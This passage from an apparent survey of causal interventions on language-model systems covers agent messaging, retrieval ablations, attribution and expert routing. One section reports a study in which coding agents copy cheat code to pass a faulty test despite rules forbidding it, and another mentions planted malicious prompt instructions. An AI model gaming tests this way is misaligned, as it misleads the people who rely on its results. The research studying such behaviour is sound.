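For Qwen, both content and sender matter, and they interact. The partner's message reduced switching by 12.9 points under the partner's name but by only 4.4 under the reader's own. Unrelated text, by contrast, reduced switching when it had no sender and increased it when it seemed to come from the partner.

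Falcon responded about as much to unrelated text as to its partner's message. If the experiment had compared the real message only with no message, the effect would have looked like a result of communication, even though any text could produce it.

The results for Gemma and Granite show that a placebo isn't always neutral. Their partner's message barely changed switching compared with no message, but reduced it by 6 and 10 points compared with unrelated text under the partner's name. This was mainly because the unrelated text increased switching. An irrelevant remark from a partner, such as that grass is green, may confuse the models. Experimenters therefore need both comparisons, and preferably several different placebos.

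For Qwen, the reader's own message worked as well as the partner's when both appeared under the partner's name. This suggests the effect didn't depend on the partner's exact words, although the two messages in a round may often have been similar.

A second experiment tested more directly whether a message has the same effect in different contexts. It paired each of two standard messages with each of two last actions by the partner, A or B. In the cooperative message, the partner said it would pursue the mutually beneficial outcome, and in the selfish message, that it would put its own score first. If the partner had just played A, the selfish message increased Gemma's expected switching by 11.9 points compared with the cooperative one. If the partner had just played B, it reduced expected switching by 24.3 points. The effect also changed direction for Granite. For these models, a high-level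 variable with the values "cooperative" and "selfish" can't predict the effect on switching unless the high-level model also includes the partner's last action.

Replaying fixed histories misses effects that accumulate during a game. In complete games, messages reduced Granite's switching by 73.5 points, but its partner's latest message alone had almost no effect. The difference must come from earlier messages, the agent's own messages, or how these combine with the history of play.

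### The same claim from different speakers

A chat model's input marks each piece of text with a role, such as the user, a tool or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether this role affects how a model treats a wrong claim. They planted an error such as 5 × 16 = 96 in a model's reasoning and selected cases where the model didn't correct it. They then repeated the claim exactly as a user message, a tool result or an entry in a memory block, and asked the model to check its reasoning. In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning.

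Moving the claim to an outside role made the model more likely to name the error and reject it. The effect was significant in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, with increases of 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination used only 30 problems.

The outside copy also draws attention to the claim by repeating it, so the researchers added controls. With Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics problems, the baseline correction rate was 16.7%. A second copy inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points. Brackets or tags without a role raised the rate to 33–40%, and the memory block raised it to 70%. About 23 points of the increase could therefore come from setting the claim apart, and the other 30 from the memory role and its label.

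The final answers changed much less, by at most 17 points in either direction, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The models often worked out the correct answer without mentioning the error. A high-level model that predicts whether the agent will report an error should therefore account for the speaker, but one that predicts only the final answer may lose little by leaving the speaker out. With only 30 problems per condition, a moderate effect on the answers remains possible.

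*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) found that the speaker mattered less in a different situation. It showed a model its own correct reasoning again, either as the model's own turn or as a quotation from another participant, before someone advised it to change its answer. It found no detectable difference between the two versions. When the first answer was wrong, however, models corrected it more often after a quotation than after their own turn in three sets of runs (16% versus 9%, 45% versus 23%, and 80% versus 71%). Chen and colleagues also found that models reject an error more often when it seems to come from someone else.

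Changing the speaker of a message often changes other things too. In one comparison in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a "verified source" and a user give the same wrong answer, but the wording and the position in the prompt also differ, so the study tests those separately. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) removes the speaker by putting the wrong answer in a corrupted log or an unknown web page. It also compares six named speakers with one line repeated six times, to test whether a model responds to the number of speakers or only to repetition. According to its title, most of the conformity remains without a speaker.

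### Messages that people can't read

Deletion and placebo tests also work on models that exchange internal states instead of text. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* uses the four message conditions described earlier, which split the effect of the real message into two parts. The first is the change in accuracy from no message to a message about another problem. The second is the further change from that unrelated message to the real one, which measures the value of the content.

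| Model and test | Real message vs none | Other problem's message vs none | Real vs other problem's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

The numbers are changes in accuracy in percentage points. In the first row, the presence of a message lowered the receiver's accuracy, but the right content made up for most of the loss, so the message seems to have no effect overall. In the third row, a message about the wrong problem helped almost as much as the real one, so there is little evidence that the receiver used the content.

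Messages that the receiver generated for itself make the third row harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B was no more accurate with these messages than with no message, so the real message had a 10-point advantage over them. But a message about another problem brought most of the same benefit, so this advantage is hard to attribute to the second agent's knowledge. The samples are also small. Qwen3-8B answered only 40 questions from MATH-500, so 10 points is a difference of four answers.

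These conditions test whether a message matters and whether it has to be about the right problem, but not what information the receiver takes from it. To test that, an experimenter would have to change one specific piece of information in the internal state, such as an intermediate result, and predict how the answer should change.

### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies agents that write code and can read a record of their teammates' earlier work. Each task contained a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code aimed at specific tests, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. Only some of the comparisons in the 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, support a causal conclusion.

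The strongest evidence comes from records that Vaid planted, which all contained the same cheating code and differed only in what surrounded it. Agents copied the cheat far more often when it was labelled "accepted" than when it was labelled "rejected", had no label, or came with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance. In one experiment, such a note lowered the copying rate from 96% to 68%.

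Since the code was identical, these experiments test what the label means to the agent reading it. But "accepted" could mean that cheating is allowed, or only that this code passes the tests. The audit line separates these meanings better, because the code had still passed the tests. However, the line also included the words "was penalized" about the cheating agent, so some agents may have responded to the threat of a penalty.

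The code itself also mattered, because it showed agents a method that worked. Most agents copied the cheat even when the record labelled it "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat still used it.

Another experiment tested whether the meaning of a chat message affects how often agents cheat. Without a message, 54 of 84 agents cheated. After the cheating agent praised its own approach in the chat, 53 did. After an honest agent warned that the test was faulty and that the rule forbade the cheat, only 18 did. Because the praise barely changed the count, the effect of the warning must come from its content or its sender rather than the mere presence of a message. The responses also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

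Vaid's most striking numbers are weaker evidence. In teams without planted records, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, the rates were 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. But nobody assigned agents to these groups at random, and some problems are easier to cheat on than others. On one of the two problems in the network experiment, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A problem that is easier to cheat on would make an agent and its teammates more likely to cheat even if they never read each other's work.

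In a separate experiment, Vaid set the number of accepted cheats in the record. For gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, raising that number from zero to one increased the rate of cheating from 44% to 96%. This 52-point increase is large, but much smaller than the 90-point difference between the groups in the live teams. Differences between the two set-ups may account for part of the gap.

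## What do interventions on retrieved documents show?

A retrieved document is the easiest variable to set in a composite system. It is ordinary text that code pastes into a prompt, so an experimenter can change it just before it reaches the reader, the language model that writes the answer. In a simple pipeline, a test then requires only one model call rather than a replay of a long run. The reader normally receives documents written by others, so an edited document is less likely to stand out than a foreign sentence in the model's own reasoning, although it can still contradict what the model learned in training.

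### Changing the query, the ranking or the text

On the shop's help page, suppose the search returns a ranked list and the reader sees the top five passages:

L = rank(W)

D = the first five passages in L

A = reader(Q, D, U)

Q is the customer's question, W the search terms, L the ranked list, D the passages, A the answer and U the reader's random draws. Changing Q can affect the answer both through the search and through the question the reader receives. To test the search alone, the experimenter changes W but gives the reader the original question. Changing the ranking alters L, which determines which passages reach the reader and in what order. Editing the text of the passages changes D without changing the search.

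An experimenter can delete the passage on refund times from D, which leaves the reader with four passages, or from the shop's website, which moves the sixth passage into the top five. If the sixth passage also gives the refund time, the answer stays the same after the deletion from the website but may change after the deletion from D. Deleting the passage from D shows how much the reader depends on it, while deleting it from the website shows what would happen if the shop took the page down.

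Some studies describe their experiments as interventions but don't change any documents. *When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a causal graph in which the query affects the answer both directly and through the prompt. Its interventions tell the model to assume that its previous answer was wrong, for example because the retrieved text was poor. Since the text itself stays the same, the results show how the model responds to doubt, not how its answer depends on the documents.

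### Removing, replacing or duplicating a passage

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (April 2026) tested the effect of single passages on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that usually require facts from two articles. A keyword search picked five passages for each question, and the model Qwen-3 8B answered from them. Jain and Vedam then removed one passage, replaced it with one that didn't support the answer, or added a second copy of it.

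They counted correct answers and also calculated F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Precision (P) is the share of words in the reader's answer that also occur in the correct answer. Recall (R) is the share of words in the correct answer that also occur in the reader's answer. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "Canberra" and the reader writes "Canberra, Australia", then P = 1/2, R = 1 and F1 = 0.67, or 67 on a scale of 0 to 100.

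The reader also listed the passages it had used and stated its confidence. Grounding is the share of the listed passages that come from articles marked as supporting the correct answer. Confidence error is the gap between the stated confidence and 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. Trace divergence combines three changes from the original run:

0.5 × (change in passages used) + 0.3 × (1 if the answer changed, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × (change in confidence)

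The change in passages used is the share of all passages listed in either run that appear in only one of them.

| Change to one passage (200 questions) | Correct | F1 | Grounding | Confidence error | Trace divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 64.0 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Removed | 28.5% | 32.9 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Replaced | 27.0% | 31.8 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Duplicated | 58.5% | 63.9 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

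Removing a passage lowered accuracy about as much as replacing it. In a further test, accuracy was 35.4% with each of three kinds of replacement, which ranged from a random passage to one that closely resembled the original. The loss therefore seems to come mainly from the missing information, rather than from a shorter prompt or a misleading substitute. With GPT-5.2 on 100 questions, accuracy fell from 69% to 48% after removal, 49% after replacement and 67% after duplication.

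Jain and Vedam preferred to change passages that the reader had listed as used and that came from a supporting article, so the 30-point loss for Qwen-3 8B is not the effect of a typical passage. Part of the trace divergence after a removal is automatic. If the reader lists two passages and the experimenter deletes one, the divergence is at least 0.25 even if the answer and confidence stay the same. Trace divergence is more informative for duplication, where it shows that the reader sometimes listed different passages or changed its confidence although accuracy stayed the same.

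### Deleting only the answer

*Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2026) studies pipelines in which a stronger model rewrites the retrieved passages before a smaller reader answers from them. Rewriting can raise the reader's F1 by tens of points, and developers usually attribute this gain to better organized evidence. Li and colleagues used a narrower edit than removing a whole passage to test how much of the gain depends on the correct answer appearing word for word in the rewrite.

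They replaced every occurrence of the answer in the rewrite with a mask marker. As a placebo, they masked a random stretch of text with the same number of words but without the answer. Across 12 combinations of reader, dataset and rewriting method, masking the answer lowered F1 by 37 to 65 points. The placebo lowered it by at most 13 points and in some combinations raised it slightly. Within each combination, masking the answer lowered F1 by 28 to 64 points more than the placebo did.

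These figures cover only questions whose correct answer appeared in both the original passages and the rewrite. In the runs with Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4.7 as readers, this left 549 to 834 of 1,000 questions. The edit did not remove paraphrases of the answer, so some readers may still have had a clue.

The results show that the readers needed the answer in the text, but rewriting must also have helped by making the answer easier to find or recognize. The original passages in these datasets include every supporting paragraph, so they usually contain the answer too. Yet on HotpotQA questions whose rewrite contained the answer, Qwen2.5-7B scored 24 with the original passages and 54 with the rewrite.

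Adding the answer to texts that lacked it had a much smaller effect than deleting it. Putting a note with the answer at the start of the rewrite raised F1 in 10 of the 12 combinations, by 0.7 to 9.7 points, but inserting the same answer in the middle lowered F1 in nine. Position can therefore matter even when the words are the same, so reranking the same five passages may change the reader's answer.

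The choice of marker also affected the scores. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar benchmark, the reader scored 4.1 points higher with a masked rewrite than with the original passages, but 3.3 to 7.8 points lower when the rewrite used one of four other replacements, such as the word "thing". The 4.1-point gain therefore doesn't reliably show that rewriting helps even without the answer. The comparison with the placebo is safer because both edits use the same marker.

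### When two passages state the same fact

Suppose two of the help page's passages both say that refunds take five days. Removing either one changes nothing, because the reader can use the other, but removing both leaves the reader without the answer. An experimenter who tests one passage at a time would conclude that neither matters. If a question instead needs one fact from each passage, removing either passage causes a failure. The table gives the loss in each case, where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

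| | Either passage is enough | Both passages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing passage 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing passage 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each passage | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Jain and Vedam found both patterns in 51 HotpotQA questions for which the search had returned two supporting passages. Removing one passage lowered F1 by 21 points on average, removing the other by 19, and removing both by 49. In seven questions, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did. This is the pattern in the table's first column, where either passage is enough, although Jain and Vedam call these passages complementary.

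Such repetition is common in long documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions about reports, papers and financial filings. For 19.5% of the questions in their main sample, the document repeated a fact needed for the answer outside the location marked as evidence. Human reviewers found copies that the original annotation had missed, which suggests a true rate of 30% to 33%.

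Yuan and colleagues then gave four models six pages that included both the marked location and a copy. When they masked the marked location, the models still got 76% to 94% of the originally correct answers right. When they masked every copy they had annotated, the models got only 20% to 53% right. For 41% to 56% of the originally correct answers, the model stayed correct under the single mask but not under the full mask. Random masks of the same area changed at most about 10% of answers. The results rest on only 25 to 32 originally correct answers per model, and the researchers chose facts they knew had copies.

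Masking one location tests whether the answer depends on that location, and masking every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model read. An experimenter could make the copies disagree, for example by writing "five days" in one passage and "seven days" in the other, and see which number appears in the answer. But the model may behave differently when it detects a contradiction.

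### Joint removal and shared credit

Removing passages together solves the problem if the experimenter knows which ones to group. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because five passages have 32 subsets but 20 have more than a million. Yuan and colleagues used a model to write down the fact in question, search for other places that might state it and check each one. Masking the copies found this way produced 78% of the additional effect of masking all the annotated copies. The method still missed almost half of the pages with copies.

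Another approach divides the credit among the passages. A passage's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of adding the passages one by one. If either passage is enough, the first one added raises the outcome from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each averages 1/2. If both are needed, the second one added gets all the credit, and the average is again 1/2. Shapley values therefore credit passages that repeat a fact, but don't show whether the passages are redundant or jointly necessary. It is useful to report single removals as well, because they distinguish the two cases.

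Exact Shapley values require a run for every subset of the retrieved documents, and scoring those runs can add errors. *MaxShapley* (2025) describes two answers that people would consider equivalent, but a model judge gave them average scores of 0.3 and 1.0. Its method avoids repeated judgments by splitting the original answer into key points and scoring how well each source supports them. This makes the credit more stable, but it measures how well a source supports the answer and doesn't test whether the reader model used that source.

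Fitting a simple statistical model to a sample of removals makes it possible to estimate the effects of many removals with less computation. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method for text in a prompt. It removes random sets of sentences and records how likely the model is to produce its original answer each time. It then fits a formula in which each sentence adds a fixed amount, its score, to the log-odds of that answer, using a technique that sets most scores to zero. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences. In tests with planted malicious instructions, ContextCite gave the instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time.

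A formula of this kind has no term for two passages acting together. If we fit the simplest version to the case where either passage is enough, using 0 and 1 instead of log-odds, each passage gets a weight of 0.5 and the baseline is 0.25. The formula then predicts 1.25 with both passages and 0.25 with neither, while the true values are 1 and 0. Yuan and colleagues found that ContextCite split credit in the same way in practice. When a fact had copies, the marked location received about a third of the score it received when there were no copies. The copies together received about as much as a single location normally would.

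Later work has reduced the computation needed for attribution but has not removed this difficulty. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out scoring, which removes one piece of text at a time, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are needed to approximate all these scores at once. Even a perfect approximation would give two interchangeable passages a score of zero each.

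### The reader's own memory

The reader model may also use information from its training to answer a question. In a control test by Jain and Vedam, Qwen-3 8B answered 22% of HotpotQA questions correctly without documents and 58% with them. A high-level model of the pipeline therefore needs a direct arrow from the question to the answer as well as the path through the documents.

Removing a document is a poor test of whether the reader used it, because the reader might take the answer from the document when it is there and give the same answer from memory when it isn't. Replacing the fact in the document with a different one, as in the capital-cities example, shows whether the answer came from the document or from memory.

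Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, made such replacements on a large scale. When a number, usually a date, appeared in both a reader's answer and the retrieved passages, they changed it to a false value throughout the passages and asked the question again. A new answer with the false value came from the passages, and one with the original value came from the reader's memory. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers with a clear result came from memory. The larger Qwen models generally relied more on memory.

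The result also depended on how far the false date was from the true one.

| Change to the date | From memory, Qwen2.5-7B | From memory, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

"Replace the date with a false one" is therefore another ambiguous intervention. A reader may accept a plausible error and reject an absurd one.

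These experiments nearly measure interchange intervention accuracy for the simple claim that the answer copies the document, but the false dates are invented rather than taken from other runs. With the default change, Qwen2.5-7B followed the passages in about 92% of clear cases. Abbas and colleagues excluded the 19% to 24% of cases, depending on the model, in which the answer contained neither date. Geiger and colleagues' rule counts such cases as mismatches, which would lower the score to between 70% and 74%.

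In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, Qwen2.5-14B reported the false date but also gave the true one and added that the source seemed wrong. These replies fit neither category, but the 13.3% figure counts them as following the passages. Without them, the share from memory would be 20%.

An early version of the experiment changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the true year, so the experiment credited some answers to memory when they came from the title. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

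Citations did not reveal which answers came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of these answers, even though the replacement had removed the stated date from every passage. Scores based on deletion did little better. Abbas and colleagues measured how often a method ranks a random answer from memory above a random answer from the passages; guessing would achieve 50%. Leave-one-out scores achieved 54% to 67%, depending on the model, and ContextCite achieved 51% on the one model tested.

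Comparing the reader's word probabilities with and without the documents worked better, at 79% on average, but this mainly shows which facts the reader can state without them. Qwen2.5-7B still followed the altered passage for 191 of the 220 facts it could state without documents.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) changed the model's memory instead of the document, by training models on some of the texts that later appeared in the prompt. They compared four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, before and after this training. The passage rankings agreed only partly, with overlap scores of 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. A causal score should fall if the training made the model less dependent on a passage, so this disagreement is not necessarily a fault, although Trinh and colleagues count it as one.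 The finding does show that such scores depend on the particular model as well as the passage.

The methods were also about as accurate as guessing, close to 50%, at identifying which passages came from the training texts. This result is weaker evidence about what the reader used, because the labels show only where the information was available.

Whether an edit to the retrieved passages fixes a wrong answer also depends on the reader. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) compares adding missing evidence and removing irrelevant passages with matched sham edits. For one Qwen reader, adding evidence changed the outcome in about a third of the eligible failures, and removing passages changed it in about a seventh. The effects differed across the four readers tested, so a developer can't treat the cause of a failure as a fixed property of the question.

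### Retrieval inside a single model

*Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) presents an early, explicit causal abstraction of how a language model retrieves information already in its prompt. The experiments involved no search engine or document collection, so the results don't describe external retrievers.

Variengien and Winsor's high-level model has two variables, a request and a context, and the answer is what the request picks out from the context. For example, the context might be a story about Bob in Paris and the request might ask for the city. They tested this model with an interchange intervention they call request-patching. They gave a language model a prompt that asked for the city in one story and recorded its internal state in a middle layer at the last word. They then wrote this state into a run on another story with a different question. If the state holds the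 request but not the first story's answer, the language model should name the city in the second story.

They ran the test on 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, using tasks that included question answering, translation and code. In 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task, the patched model gave the predicted answer more than 70% of the probability it normally gave a correct answer. They designed the tasks so that every request made sense for every context and different requests had different answers in the same context. The high-level prediction was therefore always defined, and a single word showed which request the model had answered.

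The closest equivalent in a pipeline is to change the question given to the reader while keeping the documents fixed. Request-patching shows that a similar separation between question and text can exist inside the reader. Variengien and Winsor also used request-patching to protect a model from distracting instructions in its prompt. Patching in the request from one trusted prompt raised Pythia-12b's accuracy on such prompts from 15.5% to 97.5%.

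## Can expert routing inside a model be treated as a causal variable?

The retriever on the shop's help page scores the passages and keeps the best five. A mixture-of-experts model makes the same kind of choice inside a single network. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small router scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, for the current token. The model runs only the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which appears in several studies below, has 48 such layers with 128 experts each and runs eight experts per layer, so it makes 48 routing decisions for every token.

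An experimenter with access to the weights can record and overwrite routing decisions, so they qualify as low-level variables. It is less clear whether a high-level model should contain a variable such as "the medical expert ran".

### How the router selects experts

If h is the vector that enters the layer and W holds the router's learned weights, the layer computes

r = W·h

S = the k experts with the highest scores in r

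y = the sum of g_e · E_e(h) over the experts e in S

E_e(h) is the output of expert e, and g_e is its weight. The weights come from softmax, which turns the experts' scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Some models apply softmax to the scores of all the experts, and others only to the scores of the selected ones, as in the following example.

Suppose a layer has three experts and runs the two with the highest scores. The scores are 2.00 for A, 1.01 for B and 1.00 for C. A outputs 1, B outputs 4 and C outputs −2. The layer runs A and B with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so its output is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 4 = 1.81. If B's score drops by 0.02, C replaces it with almost the same weight, and the layer's output becomes 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × (−2) = 0.19.

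The gradient misses this jump because it accounts for changes in the experts' weights but not for changes in which experts are selected. *Router Drift Control* (2026) gives the gradient of the output with respect to a selected expert's score as the expert's weight times the difference between its output and the layer's output. For B this is 0.27 × (4 − 1.81) = 0.59, which predicts a fall of about 0.01 instead of the actual 1.62. For C the gradient is zero, because a small change in an unselected expert's score has no effect while the selection stays the same.

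In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these jumps matter. They replaced active experts in up to three layers of Qwen3.6 and Gemma4 and used first and second derivatives to estimate the effect on the model's preference between two answers. In Qwen3.6, the average error was 0.0553 when routing in later layers could change, but only 0.000249 when it was held fixed. The interventions kept 91% of their average effect with later routing fixed, so the error fell much more than the effect did. Using 20 derivative samples instead of five barely improved the estimates.

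Xu and colleagues then added an estimate of the later switches. This reduced the error by 60% to 63% on Qwen3.6 and by 22% to 47% on Gemma4, but the estimate currently takes more computation than running the interventions directly. Distributed alignment search also uses gradients, so it can miss the same switches.

### What "the effect of an expert" can mean

In the example, an experimenter can test the importance of B in several ways.

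| Intervention | Layer's output |
|---|---|
| None | 1.81 |
| Set B's output to zero and keep A's weight | 0.73 |
| Remove B and raise A's weight to 1 | 1.00 |
| Remove B and let the router choose again | 0.19 |
| Use scores from another input, which select C (weight 0.73) and A (0.27) | −1.19 |

B contributed 1.08 under the routing that occurred, but removing it lowers the layer's output by 1.62 if C takes its place. With a substitute more similar to B, the drop could be close to zero. The last row tests the routing decision as a whole, using the output the layer would produce for the current input if it routed that input like another one.

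### Contributions under the original routing

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) held the routing fixed in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They gave models prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured the preference for the correct next word, "Virginia", over a wrong one, "Milan". Adding random noise to the input vectors for the road's name weakened this preference. Lu and colleagues then patched parts of the clean run into the noisy one to see which restored the preference. They defined an expert's contribution as the layer's output minus the output with that expert suppressed, without selecting a replacement or changing the other experts' weights.

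The experiment used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and 128 others to test them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, patching the whole output of layer 44 raised the model's preference for the correct word by 0.90, measured as a difference in logits (the scores that the model converts into word probabilities). Patching expert 69 alone raised it by 0.46, which was 0.40 more than the average for other active experts in the layer. A patch from an unrelated fact had almost no effect (−0.03). But the patch never made the correct word the model's top choice.

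In Mixtral-8x7B, which runs two of eight experts, the chosen expert restored less of the preference than the other active expert. The pair the router selected restored 0.30 more than other pairs on average. A high-level variable for this layer should therefore represent the pair, since the tests give no reason to single out one member.

If the noise leads the router to drop an expert, the patch adds that expert's full clean contribution to the noisy run. The result shows what effect the expert's output can have, but not whether the model would have used it.

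Developers often shrink a mixture-of-experts model by deleting the experts that seem least important according to usage statistics. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether four such statistics predict the effect of removing an expert: how often the router selects it, the size of its output, how much its activations vary, and its average weight when selected. At 200 token positions per layer, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared the damage to the model's next-token prediction.

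The experiments covered five layers in each of three models, OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 60 comparisons in total. None met the criterion for a reliable effect. Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation, was below 0.23 in every comparison.

As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them at that token. This ranking predicted the damage in the last layer of OLMoE (d = 0.231) but in none of the other 14 layers tested. They take this as evidence that their method could have found an effect of the usage statistics. However, they had dismissed a result of nearly the same size (d = 0.222) because a second statistical test did not confirm it, and the control also missed the corrected threshold on its own second test (p = 0.019, threshold 0.01). The audit is therefore good evidence that usage statistics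 are poor guides to an expert's importance at a given token, but it can't rule out weak relationships.

Redundancy may explain the result. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts from a single early or middle layer of OLMoE, the average loss rose by at most 0.083 nats, which makes the correct next token about 8% less likely. In the last layer, the average loss rose by 0.431 nats, which makes the correct token about 35% less likely, but the median rise was below 0.02 nats, so a minority of tokens accounted for most of the increase.

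A single expert can matter much more in a model designed for narrow experts. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models with 76 to 84 million parameters in which each expert reads one direction of the input vector and writes one direction of the output. With the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", setting one expert's weights to zero cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. The router could still select this expert, but its output was zero.

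This result comes from one prompt, and the expert had the highest weight in its layer. It shows that one expert can strongly affect one prediction, but it is weak evidence about the typical expert, or about models thousands of times larger whose experts can each do more.

### Removing experts and letting the router choose again

Ternovtsii and Bilak also blocked experts before the selection, so that the router had to choose others. Blocking an expert associated with words about time lowered the probability of such words by 34%, and blocking a geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23%. Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is a weak control because each layer runs only a few of its 1,024 experts, so a random one would rarely have run anyway. Blocking experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router seldom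 selected those experts for the test prompts.

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, ran a larger test of this kind on Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model. They used routing records to pick 16 experts for each of six areas: Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. They blocked each group in every layer and compared the damage with that from blocking 16 random experts. A group counted as a module only if blocking it did more damage in its own area than blocking the random experts did, and at least three times as much damage there as in any related area.

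Only the Arabic group passed the strict version of this test. Blocking it raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80 nats, compared with a limit of 0.64 for random experts and a rise of 0.43 on English. Blocking the Spanish group also harmed prediction of Arabic text, but only on one of two text collections. Blocking the code group made code much harder to predict but did not measurably change how many of 60 programming problems the model solved. "The code experts" might therefore be a useful variable in a high-level model of how Command A+ predicts code, but not in a model of whether it solves programming problems.

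### Forcing or swapping the routing decision

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) forced tokens onto chosen experts by adding a bonus to those experts' scores. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they sent a colon that introduces a data type in Python code through the experts that usually process the colon in clock times. Digits then made up 79% of the text the model wrote next, compared with 9% normally and 2% with random experts. A path for religious words, built from Chinese tokens, made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random path did. But the total probability of those English words stayed below 1%, and the generated text hardly changed.

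The bonus also raised the forced expert's weight, from about 0.42 for a typical top-ranked expert to about 0.96. When Athmaram and colleagues set the religion experts' weight to 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Forcing the religion expert to run is therefore an ambiguous intervention, because its effect also depends on the expert's weight.

Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, tested nine mixture-of-experts models on 290 pairs of solutions to reasoning problems. In each pair, one solution was correct through a certain step and the other had its first error there. The models had to judge that step as correct or incorrect. Du, Rossi and Hu tried a probe on eight of the models, and in all eight it could tell correct from incorrect steps by their router scores. They then swapped router scores between inputs to test whether the models use this information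 when judging a step.

Du and colleagues measured each judgement as a margin, which is positive if the model leans towards "incorrect". They first swapped router scores within each pair and measured how far the judgements moved towards the label of the step that supplied the scores. This movement can be misleading, because any disturbance that erased the judgements would also produce it. For example, if the margins are 2 for the wrong step and −2 for the correct one, and the swap brings both to 0, each judgement has moved by 2 towards the other step's label.

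They therefore added a stricter comparison, which keeps the judged step fixed and gives it router scores from either a correct or a wrong step in another problem. The difference between the two margins shows whether it matters that the source step is correct.

| Replacement | Judgements move in the expected direction | Correctness of the source matters |
|---|---|---|
| Router scores in one layer | Weakly | 0 of 9 models |
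| Router scores in all layers | 9 of 9 models | 1 of 9 models |
| The full internal state after one layer | 9 of 9 models | 8 of 9 models |

The swaps in all layers shifted the judgements more than random changes of the same size did, so routing affects the judgement. But the source's correctness clearly mattered only in GPT-OSS-20B. The last row of the table shows that the comparison can detect such an effect. A high-level model in which the router scores pass the information "this step is wrong" to the rest of the network would therefore fail an interchange test in most of these models, even though a probe can decode that information from the scores.

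A swap of this kind also creates an unusual combination, because the experts process one text with routing meant for another. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, made the difference between the two texts explicit. They ran the same question with and without a worked example in the prompt and split the change in a layer's output into two sums over the experts:

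change = Σ (g′_e − g_e) · E_e(h) + Σ g′_e · (E_e(h′) − E_e(h))

The primes mark the run with the worked example. The first sum is the effect of new routing on the old content, and the second is the effect of new content under the new routing. In three models, adding the routing part to every layer changed 3.1% to 4.0% of the tokens the models chose, less than half as many as the worked example itself changed. Random noise of the same size reproduced 58% to 74% of these changes, so most of the effect did not depend on the specific routing. The content part had a much larger advantage over noise.

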